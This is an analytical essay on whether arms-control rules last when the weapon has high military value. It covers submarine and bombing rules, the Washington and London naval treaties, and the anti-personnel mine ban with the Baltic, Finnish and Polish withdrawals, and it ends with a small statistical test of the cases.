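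Even a clear limit on bombing broke down when a government saw enough reason to cross it. From September 1939 to May 1940, Britain bombed German ships but generally left targets on German soil alone. It made an exception in March 1940, when it bombed a seaplane base on the island of Sylt in reply to a German raid on the British naval base at Scapa Flow. Britain deliberately abandoned the limit in May, during a campaign it was losing. Simpler rules would probably have prevented some accidental escalation, but they would not have removed the main reason for attacking merchant ships and cities, the belief that such attacks could decide the war.

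### The submarine rules today

The 1936 protocol is still in force, and governments have written no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare. Under the American military manual, submarines must follow the same rules as surface ships, although a rule may apply differently under water. Robertson's *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* describes a gap between the treaties and what states do.

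Lawyers have partly closed that gap by accepting wartime practice. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of the law by experts, would let a warship attack an enemy merchant ship that sails in convoy with warships, helps enemy intelligence or carries enough weapons to damage a warship. But *Naval warfare* (2026), the result of Red Cross-led consultations under the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, affirms that merchant ships are civilian objects. They lose this protection only while they make an effective contribution to military action and attacking them offers a definite military advantage.

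Submarine warfare has hardly tested these rules. The Lieber Institute article counts three torpedo attacks by submarines between 1945 and early 2025, all on warships. It warns that the crew of a modern submarine may have to identify a target by sound alone, because raising a periscope near a well-equipped enemy is dangerous. The crew could therefore sink a civilian ship by mistake.

Merchant ships now face attack from missiles and drones rather than submarines. These weapons cannot stop and search a ship or rescue its crew. The Maritime Executive's *Merchant Vessel Sinks After Multiple Russian Cruise Missile Hits* reports the loss of a small cargo ship off Odesa, Ukraine, in 2026. The same publication's *Turkish Owner and Crew File War Crimes Complaint Over Ukrainian Ship Attack* covers a complaint against Ukraine by the owner and surviving crew of a Turkish ship over an attack that killed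 a crew member.

### Bombing and precision weapons

The law on bombing is much stronger than it was in 1939. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilians and attacks meant to terrorise them. It also forbids treating several separate military targets in a city as one large target, as bomber commanders often did in the Second World War. The protocol protects civilian infrastructure too, which earlier standards had largely left out, according to Baker's *To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (2023). Governments still bomb cities, but their officials and commanders now risk prosecution. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system.

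Precision weapons have made these rules easier to follow. An air force that can hit one building needs fewer and smaller bombs, and has less to gain from destroying the district around it. Wrage cites a count of about 500 civilian deaths in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, where military lawyers checked proposed targets in advance. The utility view would predict this, since indiscriminate bombing adds less military value when the permitted weapons are better. Public expectations also rose, which Wrage thinks gave commanders another strong reason to comply.

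Accurate weapons do not always spare civilians. Goddard and Larkin argue that American officers came to judge a raid more by whether crews had aimed at a military target than by how many civilians it killed. Precision can also make commanders more willing to bomb in crowded places. An American officer described how, in the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, precision strikes destroyed one building after another as fighters moved between them.

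## Limits on naval tonnage: can states restrain the weapons they prize most?

In 1921, Britain, the United States and Japan had plans for new battleships, which most of their admirals expected to decide the next war at sea. Yet in February 1922 these three governments, along with France and Italy, agreed to scrap most of the new ships and cap their fleets. This agreement is the hardest case for the strong form of the utility view to explain, since that view holds that only bans on low-value weapons last.

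### Why battleships seemed decisive

Navies compared their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. Battle cruisers carried similar guns to battleships but usually gave up some armour for speed. Officers had learned from the American writer Alfred Thayer Mahan to seek one great battle between the main fleets, after which the winner could protect its own shipping and cut off the loser's. Cruisers and submarines could help, but most admirals thought only a capital ship could stand up to another. Admiral Beatty, the head of Britain's navy, planned to resign if his government surrendered naval supremacy to the United States.

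The United States had begun a programme of 16 capital ships in 1916, and 15 were still unfinished in the autumn of 1921. Japan's "eight-eight" plan called for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain intended to build four ships larger than the *Hood*, its biggest ship. The historian Thomas Buckley, in a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994), estimates that finishing all three programmes would probably have produced a 10:11:9 ratio of American, British and Japanese tonnage by 1928.

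### Why the rivals agreed to stop

None of the three governments could easily pay for this. Even Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and the architect of the eight-eight plan, told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. Britain owed American lenders a huge war debt, and one of its admirals estimated that a Pacific fleet of 16 capital ships would cost £14 million a year to run. The United States was richer, but Congress seemed unlikely to vote the money to finish the 1916 programme.

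Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the Washington conference on its opening day, 12 November 1921, by offering to scrap all 15 unfinished American ships, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that "one program inevitably leads to another", so governments had to end the competition rather than regulate it. The Associated Press report *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) put the total to be scrapped by the American, British and Japanese navies at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. Hughes also proposed that no one start a new capital ship for ten years.

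Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a powerful battleship it had nearly finished, so the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. France accepted a small share of capital ships only after the others dropped Hughes's proposed caps on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

The hardest argument was over Japan's share. Hughes offered it 60 per cent of the American tonnage, but its navy wanted 70. According to Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, Japanese planners believed that the American fleet needed an advantage of at least 1.5 to 1 to fight its way across the Pacific. A 70 per cent share would keep the American advantage just below that threshold, at 1.43 to 1, while 60 per cent would raise it to 1.67 to 1.

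Kato accepted 60 per cent in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not strengthen their bases in much of the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without such bases, neither country could easily keep a large fleet near Japan, whatever the ratio.

### The terms of 1922

The final text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set a tonnage ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies and about 1.7 each for France and Italy.

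| Power | Capital-ship tonnage allowed | Aircraft-carrier tonnage allowed | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 22, falling to 20 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, though each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons, and new ones could not carry guns larger than 8 inches, but each power could build as many of these ships as it liked.

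The building holiday ran until November 1931, with exceptions for the two new British ships and a few French and Italian replacements. Navies had to sink or break up the surplus ships, or convert them into targets. In 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished *Washington*, which it had launched three years earlier.

The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. A member at war could suspend most of its obligations, so the governments never promised to keep the caps in wartime.

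### What made the cap workable

A battleship's main task was to fight other battleships, so the value of an extra one depended on what the enemy built. If two navies with 20 battleships each add ten more, both spend heavily and neither gains an advantage, but if only one builds, it leads by 30 to 20. An agreed ratio therefore lets states give up ships that their rivals would have matched. A defender of the utility view could say that such ships have little marginal military value, because the definition of that value takes the enemy's response into account.

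Although the bargain was attractive, each navy would still have gained a great deal by building extra battleships while the others kept to the treaty. The visibility of battleship construction prevented this. Building one took about three years or more, which gave rivals time to start their own before it was ready. In the terms of the earlier worked example, retaliation could begin before the cheater had gained anything. The treaty had no inspectors, but it required each member to announce when it began a replacement ship and to give the ship's displacement and main dimensions.

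Only five governments had to agree, and only three of them had large building programmes. The timing of their meeting also helped. Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer estimates that after another year of work, five American battleships and two battle cruisers would probably have been more than half finished and much harder to scrap.

### Cruisers, carriers and false tonnages

The competition then moved to ships that the treaty did not limit in number. Navies built cruisers up to the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and Japanese officers came to regard these as "semi-capital ships". Japan planned to use them, along with large submarines, to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. At Geneva in 1927, Britain, the United States and Japan tried to cap cruisers, but Britain wanted more than the United States because it had a worldwide empire to defend. The talks failed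 after about six weeks.

Even so, the cruiser race cost much less than a battleship race would have. States did restrain their capital ships, although this did not end naval competition.

Substitution also helped aircraft carriers develop, because the treaty allowed navies to convert some hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. The United States converted two battle cruisers into the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted two capital ships into the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Aircraft from both Japanese carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By the end of the Second World War, carriers had replaced battleships as the most important warships, so the weapon that governments had valued most when they limited it in 1922 was no longer the one that mattered most.

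Some navies also cheated on size. The treaty measured a ship's displacement, or weight, with its crew, ammunition and stores on board but without fuel, although no warship went to sea that way. Foreign observers could count a rival's cruisers but could not easily weigh them. Italy's *Zara* class and Japan's *Takao* class both exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons, and Italy's battleships of the 1930s exceeded theirs by about 5,000. Some of the excess was deliberate, and some arose because designers underestimated the weight. The extra tons made each ship stronger and were far easier to hide than an extra battleship would have been.

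### Japan turns against the ratio

The Japanese navy never fully accepted its share. Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser in Washington, thought the ratio endangered Japan and insulted it as a sovereign nation. On the day Japan agreed to 60 per cent, people saw him in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now". Kato Tomosaburo (no relation) had overruled him but died in August 1923. By then the naval and army staffs had adopted a defence policy in which they called a clash with the United States inevitable.

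The treaty also harmed officers' careers. In 1922 the naval academy admitted fewer than a fifth as many cadets as the year before. As commander of the fleet, Kato Kanji tried to make up for the shortage of ships with relentless night exercises, and in August 1927 four cruisers collided in the dark, causing 120 casualties.

Other Japanese officers thought the ratio served Japan well. A navy committee concluded in 1928 that the treaty was "on the whole advantageous", because it held back two industrial powers that Japan could not hope to outbuild. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* attributes much the same reasoning to Kato Tomosaburo. Japanese officers disagreed about the ratio despite having the same facts, which suggests that beliefs within the navy mattered as well as the value of the ships.

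Supporters of limits won again at the London conference of 1930. Under the treaty of 22 April, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers agreed not to start any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan also capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not join these caps because they could not settle their rivalry with each other.

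Japan was allowed nearly 70 per cent as much tonnage as the United States in these smaller types overall, and equal tonnage in submarines. Its formal limit for heavy cruisers was 60 per cent of the American tonnage, but the United States promised to delay building three of its own so that Japan would stay slightly above 70 per cent until 1936. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted these terms over the objections of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year.

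In September 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria, and over the next few years opponents of the treaties gained control of the navy. They demanded equality with Britain and the United States. The end came in stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives two years' notice that it will end the Washington treaty |
| 9 December 1935 | The five powers meet in London to negotiate a replacement |
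| 15 January 1936 | Japan leaves the conference after the others refuse it equality |
| 25 March 1936 | Britain, France and the United States sign a new treaty |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and most of the 1930 treaty expire |

The 1936 agreement, whose text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, required its members to exchange information about their building plans. It limited the size of ships and guns but no longer limited the total size of each fleet. Scharre and Lamberth describe its "escalator clause", which let the members raise their limits if Japan did not sign. Japan stayed out, and in 1938 the members raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons.

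Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. Japanese planners expected the United States to hesitate before building an equal, because such a ship would be too wide for the Panama Canal. They saw a large military advantage in escaping the cap, as the utility view would predict. But battleships had been valued at least as highly in 1922, when Japan accepted the limits. Japan's aims had changed more, since its leaders were now willing to risk war with the United States to expand in China.

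### Did the limits hurt the democracies?

Scholars disagree about whether Britain and the United States would have been better off without the treaties. Corelli Barnett called the Washington conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". He thought Britain should have built more ships and renewed its alliance with Japan, which it gave up as part of the wider settlement. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz suggested that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because voters and parliaments would have refused to pay for a naval race anyway.

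Maurer rejects both views. Against Berkowitz, he points out that Britain had reluctantly decided by early 1921 to compete, and that earlier attempts to reach a naval agreement had failed. He also doubts that Barnett's alternative would have made Britain safer, since it risked a rivalry with the United States on the scale of the earlier one with Germany. But he thinks Britain and the United States made "a serious strategic blunder" in the 1930s by trying to preserve the limits when Japan's departure should have led them to rearm faster.

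Maurer's division between the two decades is persuasive, though the treaty was not the only reason for slow rearmament. For years, Congress did not fund even the full fleet the treaties allowed. Britain's loss of industrial capacity is easier to trace to the building holiday. Beatty had warned that idle shipyards would lose the ability to build large warships, and in 1938 Britain had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia because its own steelworks could not make enough.

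### A failure or a success?

One can argue that the treaties failed because they ended before the war they were supposed to help prevent. Japan left five years before it attacked Pearl Harbor, once it had a strong reason to exceed the limits. By then the limits may also have slowed its opponents' preparations.

The case for calling the treaties a success rests on their stated aims. The 1922 treaty had two, to help maintain peace and "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament", and the treaties achieved the second for 14 years. Governments destroyed ships they had spent years paying for, and none secretly built an extra battleship. Japan also gave the required notice before it left. Few rules on less valued weapons have worked as well in peacetime.

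The second reading seems fairer for a treaty about peacetime building, and it disproves the simple claim that states will never limit a weapon they prize. It does not refute the strong form of the utility view, because war never tested the caps. Nor does it refute Royse's narrower claim that no state willingly accepts limits on an effective weapon when those limits would leave it worse off. In 1922 each of the three main naval powers could believe that the ratio left it no worse off than an arms race would, and Japan withdrew once its leaders no longer believed this.

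## Anti-personnel mines: what happens to a ban when the weapon becomes useful again

Japan left the naval treaties when its leaders' aims changed, although the treaties' caps had stayed the same. The mine ban allows a similar comparison over time. The wording of the Ottawa Treaty has not changed since 1997, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made several members much more afraid of a land war. If military value decides which bans last, those members should be the ones that leave or violate the treaty.

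### What an anti-personnel mine adds

Anti-personnel mines slow attackers, giving defenders more time to shoot at them, and push them towards ground that suits the defence. They also protect anti-tank mines, which enemy engineers could otherwise walk up to and lift by hand. They rarely stop an attack by themselves. Defenders have to watch a minefield and be ready to fire on it, or the enemy can clear a path unopposed.

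The treaty allows armies some close substitutes, such as anti-tank mines and explosive charges that a soldier sets off when he sees the enemy. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes a Russian mine, the MOB, that a soldier can fire himself, which the treaty allows, or fit with a tripwire or seismic fuze so that the victim sets it off, which the treaty forbids. The added military value of the banned version therefore comes from its automatic trigger, which works at night, in fog and when no soldier is free to keep watch. A farmer or a child can also set it off for as long as the mine stays live.

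### The Red Cross and the Pentagon disagree

The Red Cross was already calling for a ban when it published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* in 1996. For the study, Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Armies seldom mapped, marked and watched their minefields as their own manuals required, and the mines often injured the troops who had laid them. He concluded that the mines had, at best, marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. Dozens of military officers endorsed the findings.

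Few weapons decide a war on their own, so Blagden's main test was hard to pass. A minefield that delays an attack by an hour may save a position without changing who wins the war. His finding about poor practice weakens the case for mines more, because it suggests that armies often failed to get even this local benefit.

The American government wanted to keep mines mainly to defend South Korea. Seoul is only about 40 kilometres from the border, and American planners wanted mines to delay a North Korean invasion until reinforcements arrived. At the treaty negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and another for the anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and President Clinton declined to sign.

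Some American officers disagreed with this policy. In 1996, fifteen retired commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. James Hollingsworth, a former commander in Korea, thought mines would help little there and would hinder American forces as they advanced.

### A treaty without the states that most wanted mines

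Governments first tried to limit mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework that produced the laser protocol. Its decisions need consensus, so states that wanted to keep mines could block a ban, and the talks ended in 1996 with only modest new limits. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which six organisations founded in 1992, wanted a complete prohibition.

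In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Global Rift describes how Canada worked outside the UN's disarmament machinery, with campaigners and with small and medium-sized states that already agreed with each other. The treaty came into force in March 1999. It forbids members to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations.

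This method produced a clear rule, but many of the governments that most valued mines stayed out. Russia, China, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have never joined. In a UN debate in November 2024, India, Pakistan, South Korea and three other non-members said they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. Royse would have expected such states to stay out. Many of the states that did join had little use for mines.

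### The record up to 2026

The treaty has still achieved a lot in practice. Besides destroying their stockpiles, 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Global Rift reports that the number of contaminated states fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, though the 2024 figure includes a few disputed territories. MAG's figure for the latest survey is at least 65, including places where contamination is only suspected.

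Mine clearance has slowed. Landmine Monitor 2026, the latest edition of the campaigners' survey, found that 22 members cleared 388.3 square kilometres in 2025, 18 per cent less than the year before, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). A separate survey, summarised in MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), also found a decline, of about 7 per cent, but counted only 162.88 square kilometres cleared worldwide, along with 115,453 mines destroyed.

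Casualties from mines and unexploded munitions rose by 10 per cent in 2025, to the highest total since 2020. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both use mines widely, had 1,891 casualties, and Syria had 1,602. Neither country belongs to the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes Syria's increase to people returning home after the fall of the Assad government. The total therefore partly reflects old mines and unexploded shells, and is a poor measure of how many armies are breaking the ban now.

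Non-members also changed their behaviour, though unevenly. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. By 2025 campaigners listed 12 that still made them or had not ruled it out, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making them. The United States has barely used such mines since 1991. In December 2024, 173 countries voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia voted against.

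Stigma may have restrained non-members that had no pressing need for mines, but it did not stop India from laying an estimated two million along its border with Pakistan when the two countries came close to war in 2001–02. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the survey began in 1999.

Landmine Monitor 2026 found new use by the governments of Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine, and by armed groups in a dozen countries. Of these five countries, only Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. Cambodia, another member, may also have broken it. Thailand says that Cambodian troops laid new mines along their disputed border in 2025, injuring Thai soldiers on patrol before and after four days of fighting in July. Cambodia says the mines were old. A British mine expert judged from pictures that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months, but Landmine Monitor 2026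 does not identify who laid them.

### What minefields achieved in Ukraine

Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, some made as recently as 2021. Ukraine's foreign ministry says their mass use has given Russia "an asymmetric advantage". Ukraine wanted to free itself from the treaty banning the mines, so the ministry had a reason to stress this, but the fighting of 2023 gives the claim some support.

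That June, Ukrainian brigades with Western tanks attacked fortified Russian lines in the Zaporizhzhia region. Mines disabled many of the leading vehicles, and Russian artillery, helicopters and drones then hit the ones that had stopped. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, reported that Russian troops deepened their minefields from about 120 metres to as much as 500. Ukrainian units began to advance on foot while engineers cleared narrow paths by hand under fire, but the offensive never came close to the coast.

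Anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, stopped the vehicles. Anti-personnel mines mattered more afterwards, when they made clearing by hand slower and more dangerous. Ukraine also had little air cover, and many of its brigades were new, so it is hard to say how much further its troops would have got against lawful mines alone. The offensive is better evidence that minefields work when an army watches them and covers them with fire, which Blagden found armies seldom did.

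Russian tactics later made anti-personnel mines more useful to Ukraine as well. By late 2024, Russian assaults often began with small groups of infantry on foot, who can walk past anti-tank mines.

Drones have since made anti-personnel mines both more useful and easier to replace. They can drop mines onto a path that engineers have just cleared, a use that MAG calls a growing humanitarian concern. They also let a few soldiers watch a long minefield. But drones can attack infantry directly, which makes them a lawful substitute for mines.

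### American mines and Ukraine's "suspension"

In June 2022, the Biden administration promised not to export anti-personnel mines or help anyone use them outside the Korean peninsula. In November and December 2024, it announced two shipments to Ukraine, apparently ending an export moratorium in force since 1992. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that Russian attacks now began with soldiers on foot and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. This is unusually direct evidence for the utility view, because a government set aside its own restriction after a change in tactics made the weapon more useful.

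American officials said the mines ran on batteries and would become inert within two weeks. The treaty makes no exception for such mines, so Ukraine broke it by accepting them. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth revoked Biden's policy, which had limited American use of anti-personnel mines to Korea, and ordered his department to write one without that limit.

Ukraine was already in breach before the American shipments, because it had not destroyed its old stocks by its June 2010 deadline. It says it is still investigating reports that its forces used rockets to scatter mines around the city of Izium in 2022. Soldiers' social media posts point to more recent use, though ICBL-CMC could not establish how much.

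On 18 July 2025, Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war. It could not leave during the war because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only after the fighting ends. Its legislators cited a general rule that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. They argued that Ukraine had joined relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

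ICBL-CMC answers that governments wrote the treaty to apply in war as well as peace, regardless of who starts the war, and deliberately ruled out exceptions. That seems the better legal argument. But the one member that was fighting for its survival did not hold to the ban, despite a clause meant to bind members in wartime.

### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced its plan to leave on 1 April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat, but leaving would let it prepare "in a more versatile way".

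Eight members of the treaty had a land border with Russia at the time.

| Member bordering Russia | Joined | Gave notice | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | Left on 10 January 2026 |
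| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | Left on 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | 2005 | No | Says it has suspended the treaty |
| Norway | 1998 | No | Member |
| Belarus | 2003 | No | Member, and an ally of Russia |

Exposure to Russia almost perfectly predicts which members have left the treaty or claim to have suspended it. Seven members border Russia, not counting Belarus, which has no reason to fear a Russian attack, and six of them have done one or the other. None of the more than 150 members elsewhere has done either.

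Most members of the treaty have stayed in it, and new ones are still joining. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, but neither has an army that would want mines. Lebanon is a more informative case because it joined in 2026 in the middle of an armed conflict. Still, most of the 162 members do not expect an invasion, so their membership does not show that the ban would hold if they faced one.

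### Had mines become more useful, or neighbours more afraid?

Some of the states leaving the treaty are spending money on mines, which is better evidence of their views than ministers' speeches. Finland's army wants to buy a million mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said preparations began as soon as the withdrawal took effect. The army is still finding out which companies are interested and hopes production will start in 2028. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty. Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million from its own manufacturers, according to figures from the charity Norwegian People's Aid in Teknisk Ukeblad.

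In late 2024 Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, argued that Russia's use of massed infantry in Ukraine showed that mines were needed. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the plan to Russia's rebuilding of its forces near NATO's northern members.

Yet military officers in three of the five countries had recently said they could do without the mines. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces said they did not regard them as "a critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said more modern weapons could have the same or a stronger effect. He called mines a small addition to other obstacles, of little use against mechanised infantry, and said watching minefields around the clock would take too many soldiers. In December 2024 his Estonian counterpart, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary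 committee that Estonia did not currently need to leave the treaty to defend itself.

These judgements carry more weight than campaigners' because the officers would have used the mines themselves. Raymond Johansen, head of Norwegian People's Aid, also says anti-personnel mines have very limited value in modern war, but his organisation clears mines and supports the ban.

The timing fits poorly with a simple version of the utility view. The effect of Russian minefields in the summer of 2023 was already widely known when Latvia and Estonia made their assessments. Little new evidence about mines can have appeared between December 2024, when Merilo spoke, and the ministers' statement three months later. The larger change in those months was political, as a new American administration opened talks with Russia and raised doubts about whether it would defend its European allies.

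The ministers also wanted to show Russia that they would do whatever was necessary to defend their territory. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said at the time that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines. A government that leaves a treaty without wanting the weapon does so mostly to have the option of using it later, or to show resolve alongside its neighbours.

The utility view can explain some of this. An army that expects American aircraft within days needs mines less than one that may have to hold a border alone for weeks. If the governments that left the treaty had begun to doubt that help would come, mines could have become more valuable to them even though the weapons worked no better. On this reading, they left because they expected to need mines in such a war, whether or not their officers had yet asked for them.

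Reciprocity explains less of the withdrawals. These countries joined the treaty and stayed for more than a decade even though Russia never joined and the ban bound only their side of the border. Russia's heavy use of mines since 2022 may still have made the imbalance harder to accept.

The stigma against anti-personnel mines did not stop the five countries from leaving the treaty, though they had shared it, at least in public. All five had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine and regularly voted for the UN resolution supporting the treaty. In October 2024, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in a statement reaffirming its commitment to the treaty, less than six months before it announced that it would leave. At least 22 treaty members objected to the withdrawals, and more than 80,000 people signed a petition against them. Leaving together probably made the criticism easier for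 each country to bear.

### Why Norway stayed

Norway is the only NATO member with a land border with Russia that has kept to the ban. It had destroyed its mines before the treaty existed and hosted the negotiations in 1997, so leaving would have meant rejecting a policy it had helped to create. In April 2025 its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision to leave. He argued that if countries weakened their commitment, the stigma against mines would fade and warring parties elsewhere would find it easier to use them again.

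Norway may also need mines less than its neighbours do. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated far north, more than 1,000 kilometres from Oslo. Finland has more than 1,300 kilometres to defend. But border length cannot be the whole explanation, because Estonia's border is only about 340 kilometres long, and much of it runs through a lake and along a river. Estonia has much less room to retreat, since its capital is about 200 kilometres from the border and an invader could overrun much of the country before allied reinforcements arrived.

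Norway's decision to stay in the treaty fits both explanations, because its government was proud of the treaty and mines would add little on its border. The case would be clearer evidence for stigma if Norwegian commanders had asked for mines and the government had refused.

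## Does low military value predict success across the cases?

The utility view fits some of the seven cases well and others badly. Counting them together shows how strong the overall pattern is, but it means giving each weapon's military value and each rule's record a simple rating. The values below reflect what governments thought when they made each rule, which reduces hindsight bias. The outcomes follow Scharre and Lamberth's judgments from 2022, before any state had left the mine ban.

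| Case | Value when governments made the rule | Outcome as of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Low: few armies besides Britain's used them | Held: armies have largely kept them out of battle |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low: no army had built its plans around them | Held: no confirmed use since the ban, though war has barely tested it |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 | Low: gas had not decided the First World War, and soldiers now had masks | Held: the main European enemies did not use gas against each other in battle |
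| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Low: most governments that joined thought they could do without them | Held: members destroyed millions of mines and very few members used any |
| Submarines, 1930 and 1936 | High: several governments had refused to give them up | Failed: navies sank merchant ships without warning |
| Bombing of towns, 1907 | High: most great powers would not renew the balloon ban | Failed: air forces bombed cities in both world wars |
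| Naval tonnage, 1922 | High: most admirals expected battleships to decide the next war | Failed: the caps lapsed before the war |

All four low-value bans held and all three high-value limits failed, exactly as the utility view predicts.

### How much depends on the coding

Fisher's exact test, a method for small tables, gives a rough idea of how likely this fit would be by chance. If military value had no effect and four of the seven rules held by luck, all 35 ways to pick four rules out of seven would be equally likely. Only one of them picks the four low-value bans, so the probability of a fit this close is 1 in 35.

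The answer depends heavily on a few debatable codes. The test is one-sided, so the last column counts only results that favour the utility view at least as strongly as the observed result.

| Coding | Low-value bans that held | High-value limits that held | How often chance does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes as of 2022 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 in 35 |
| Mines count as a failure | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 in 35 |
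| Mines count as a failure and naval tonnage as a success | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 13 in 35 |
| The same, with gas coded as high value | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 22 in 35 |
| Mines count as a failure but as high value; naval tonnage as a failure | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1 in 35 |

The last row restores the perfect fit by coding mines as valuable after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That coding may be correct, but changing it because five states left the treaty would mean using the outcome to measure the cause. The evidence from before the withdrawals, including the judgements of the countries' own officers, is divided on their value.

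These fractions do not measure the odds that the utility view is wrong, because the seven cases are not a random sample. They are well documented and differ in kind, but another writer might have chosen others.

If durability means restraint under the pressure of war, the fairest test excludes the limits on naval tonnage and the ban on blinding lasers, because war has hardly tested either. If mines count as a failure, two of the three remaining low-value bans held and both high-value limits failed. If the two successes were distributed at random among these five cases, both would fall in the low-value group 3 times in 10.

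Treating each weapon as one case also hides some failures. Governments saw little military value in gas shells and balloon bombing when they banned them in 1899, yet neither ban lasted. Counting the 1899, 1925 and 1993 rules on gas and the two on bombing separately gives ten rules. If mines count as a failure and naval tonnage as a success, four of the seven low-value rules held, compared with one of the three high-value ones. A gap at least this large in favor of low-value rules would occur by chance half the time. If naval tonnage counts as a failure, none of the high-value rules held, and the probability of such a gap by chance falls to one in six.

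The utility view can explain the failures of 1899, because gas and aircraft later proved useful. But this explanation depends on the weapons' value in war, which nobody knew when states made the rules. Low military value at signing seems to be a better predictor of whether states will accept a ban than of whether they will keep it.

### A longer list of attempts

In an appendix, Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They judged 26 broadly successful, counting two with qualified verdicts. Another 12 failed, were short-lived or later collapsed. Three had partial success, and the results of the other three are unknown.

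The appendix does not rate military value, so it cannot be used to test the utility view directly. It records why states wanted each rule, which is a crude substitute for such a rating. Rules against unnecessary suffering, for example, should mostly cover weapons that armies can do without.

| Only motive listed | Attempts with a known result | Broadly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unnecessary suffering | 11 | 10 |
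| Reducing civilian casualties | 8 | 2 |
| Limiting arms races or keeping strategic stability | 14 | 9 |

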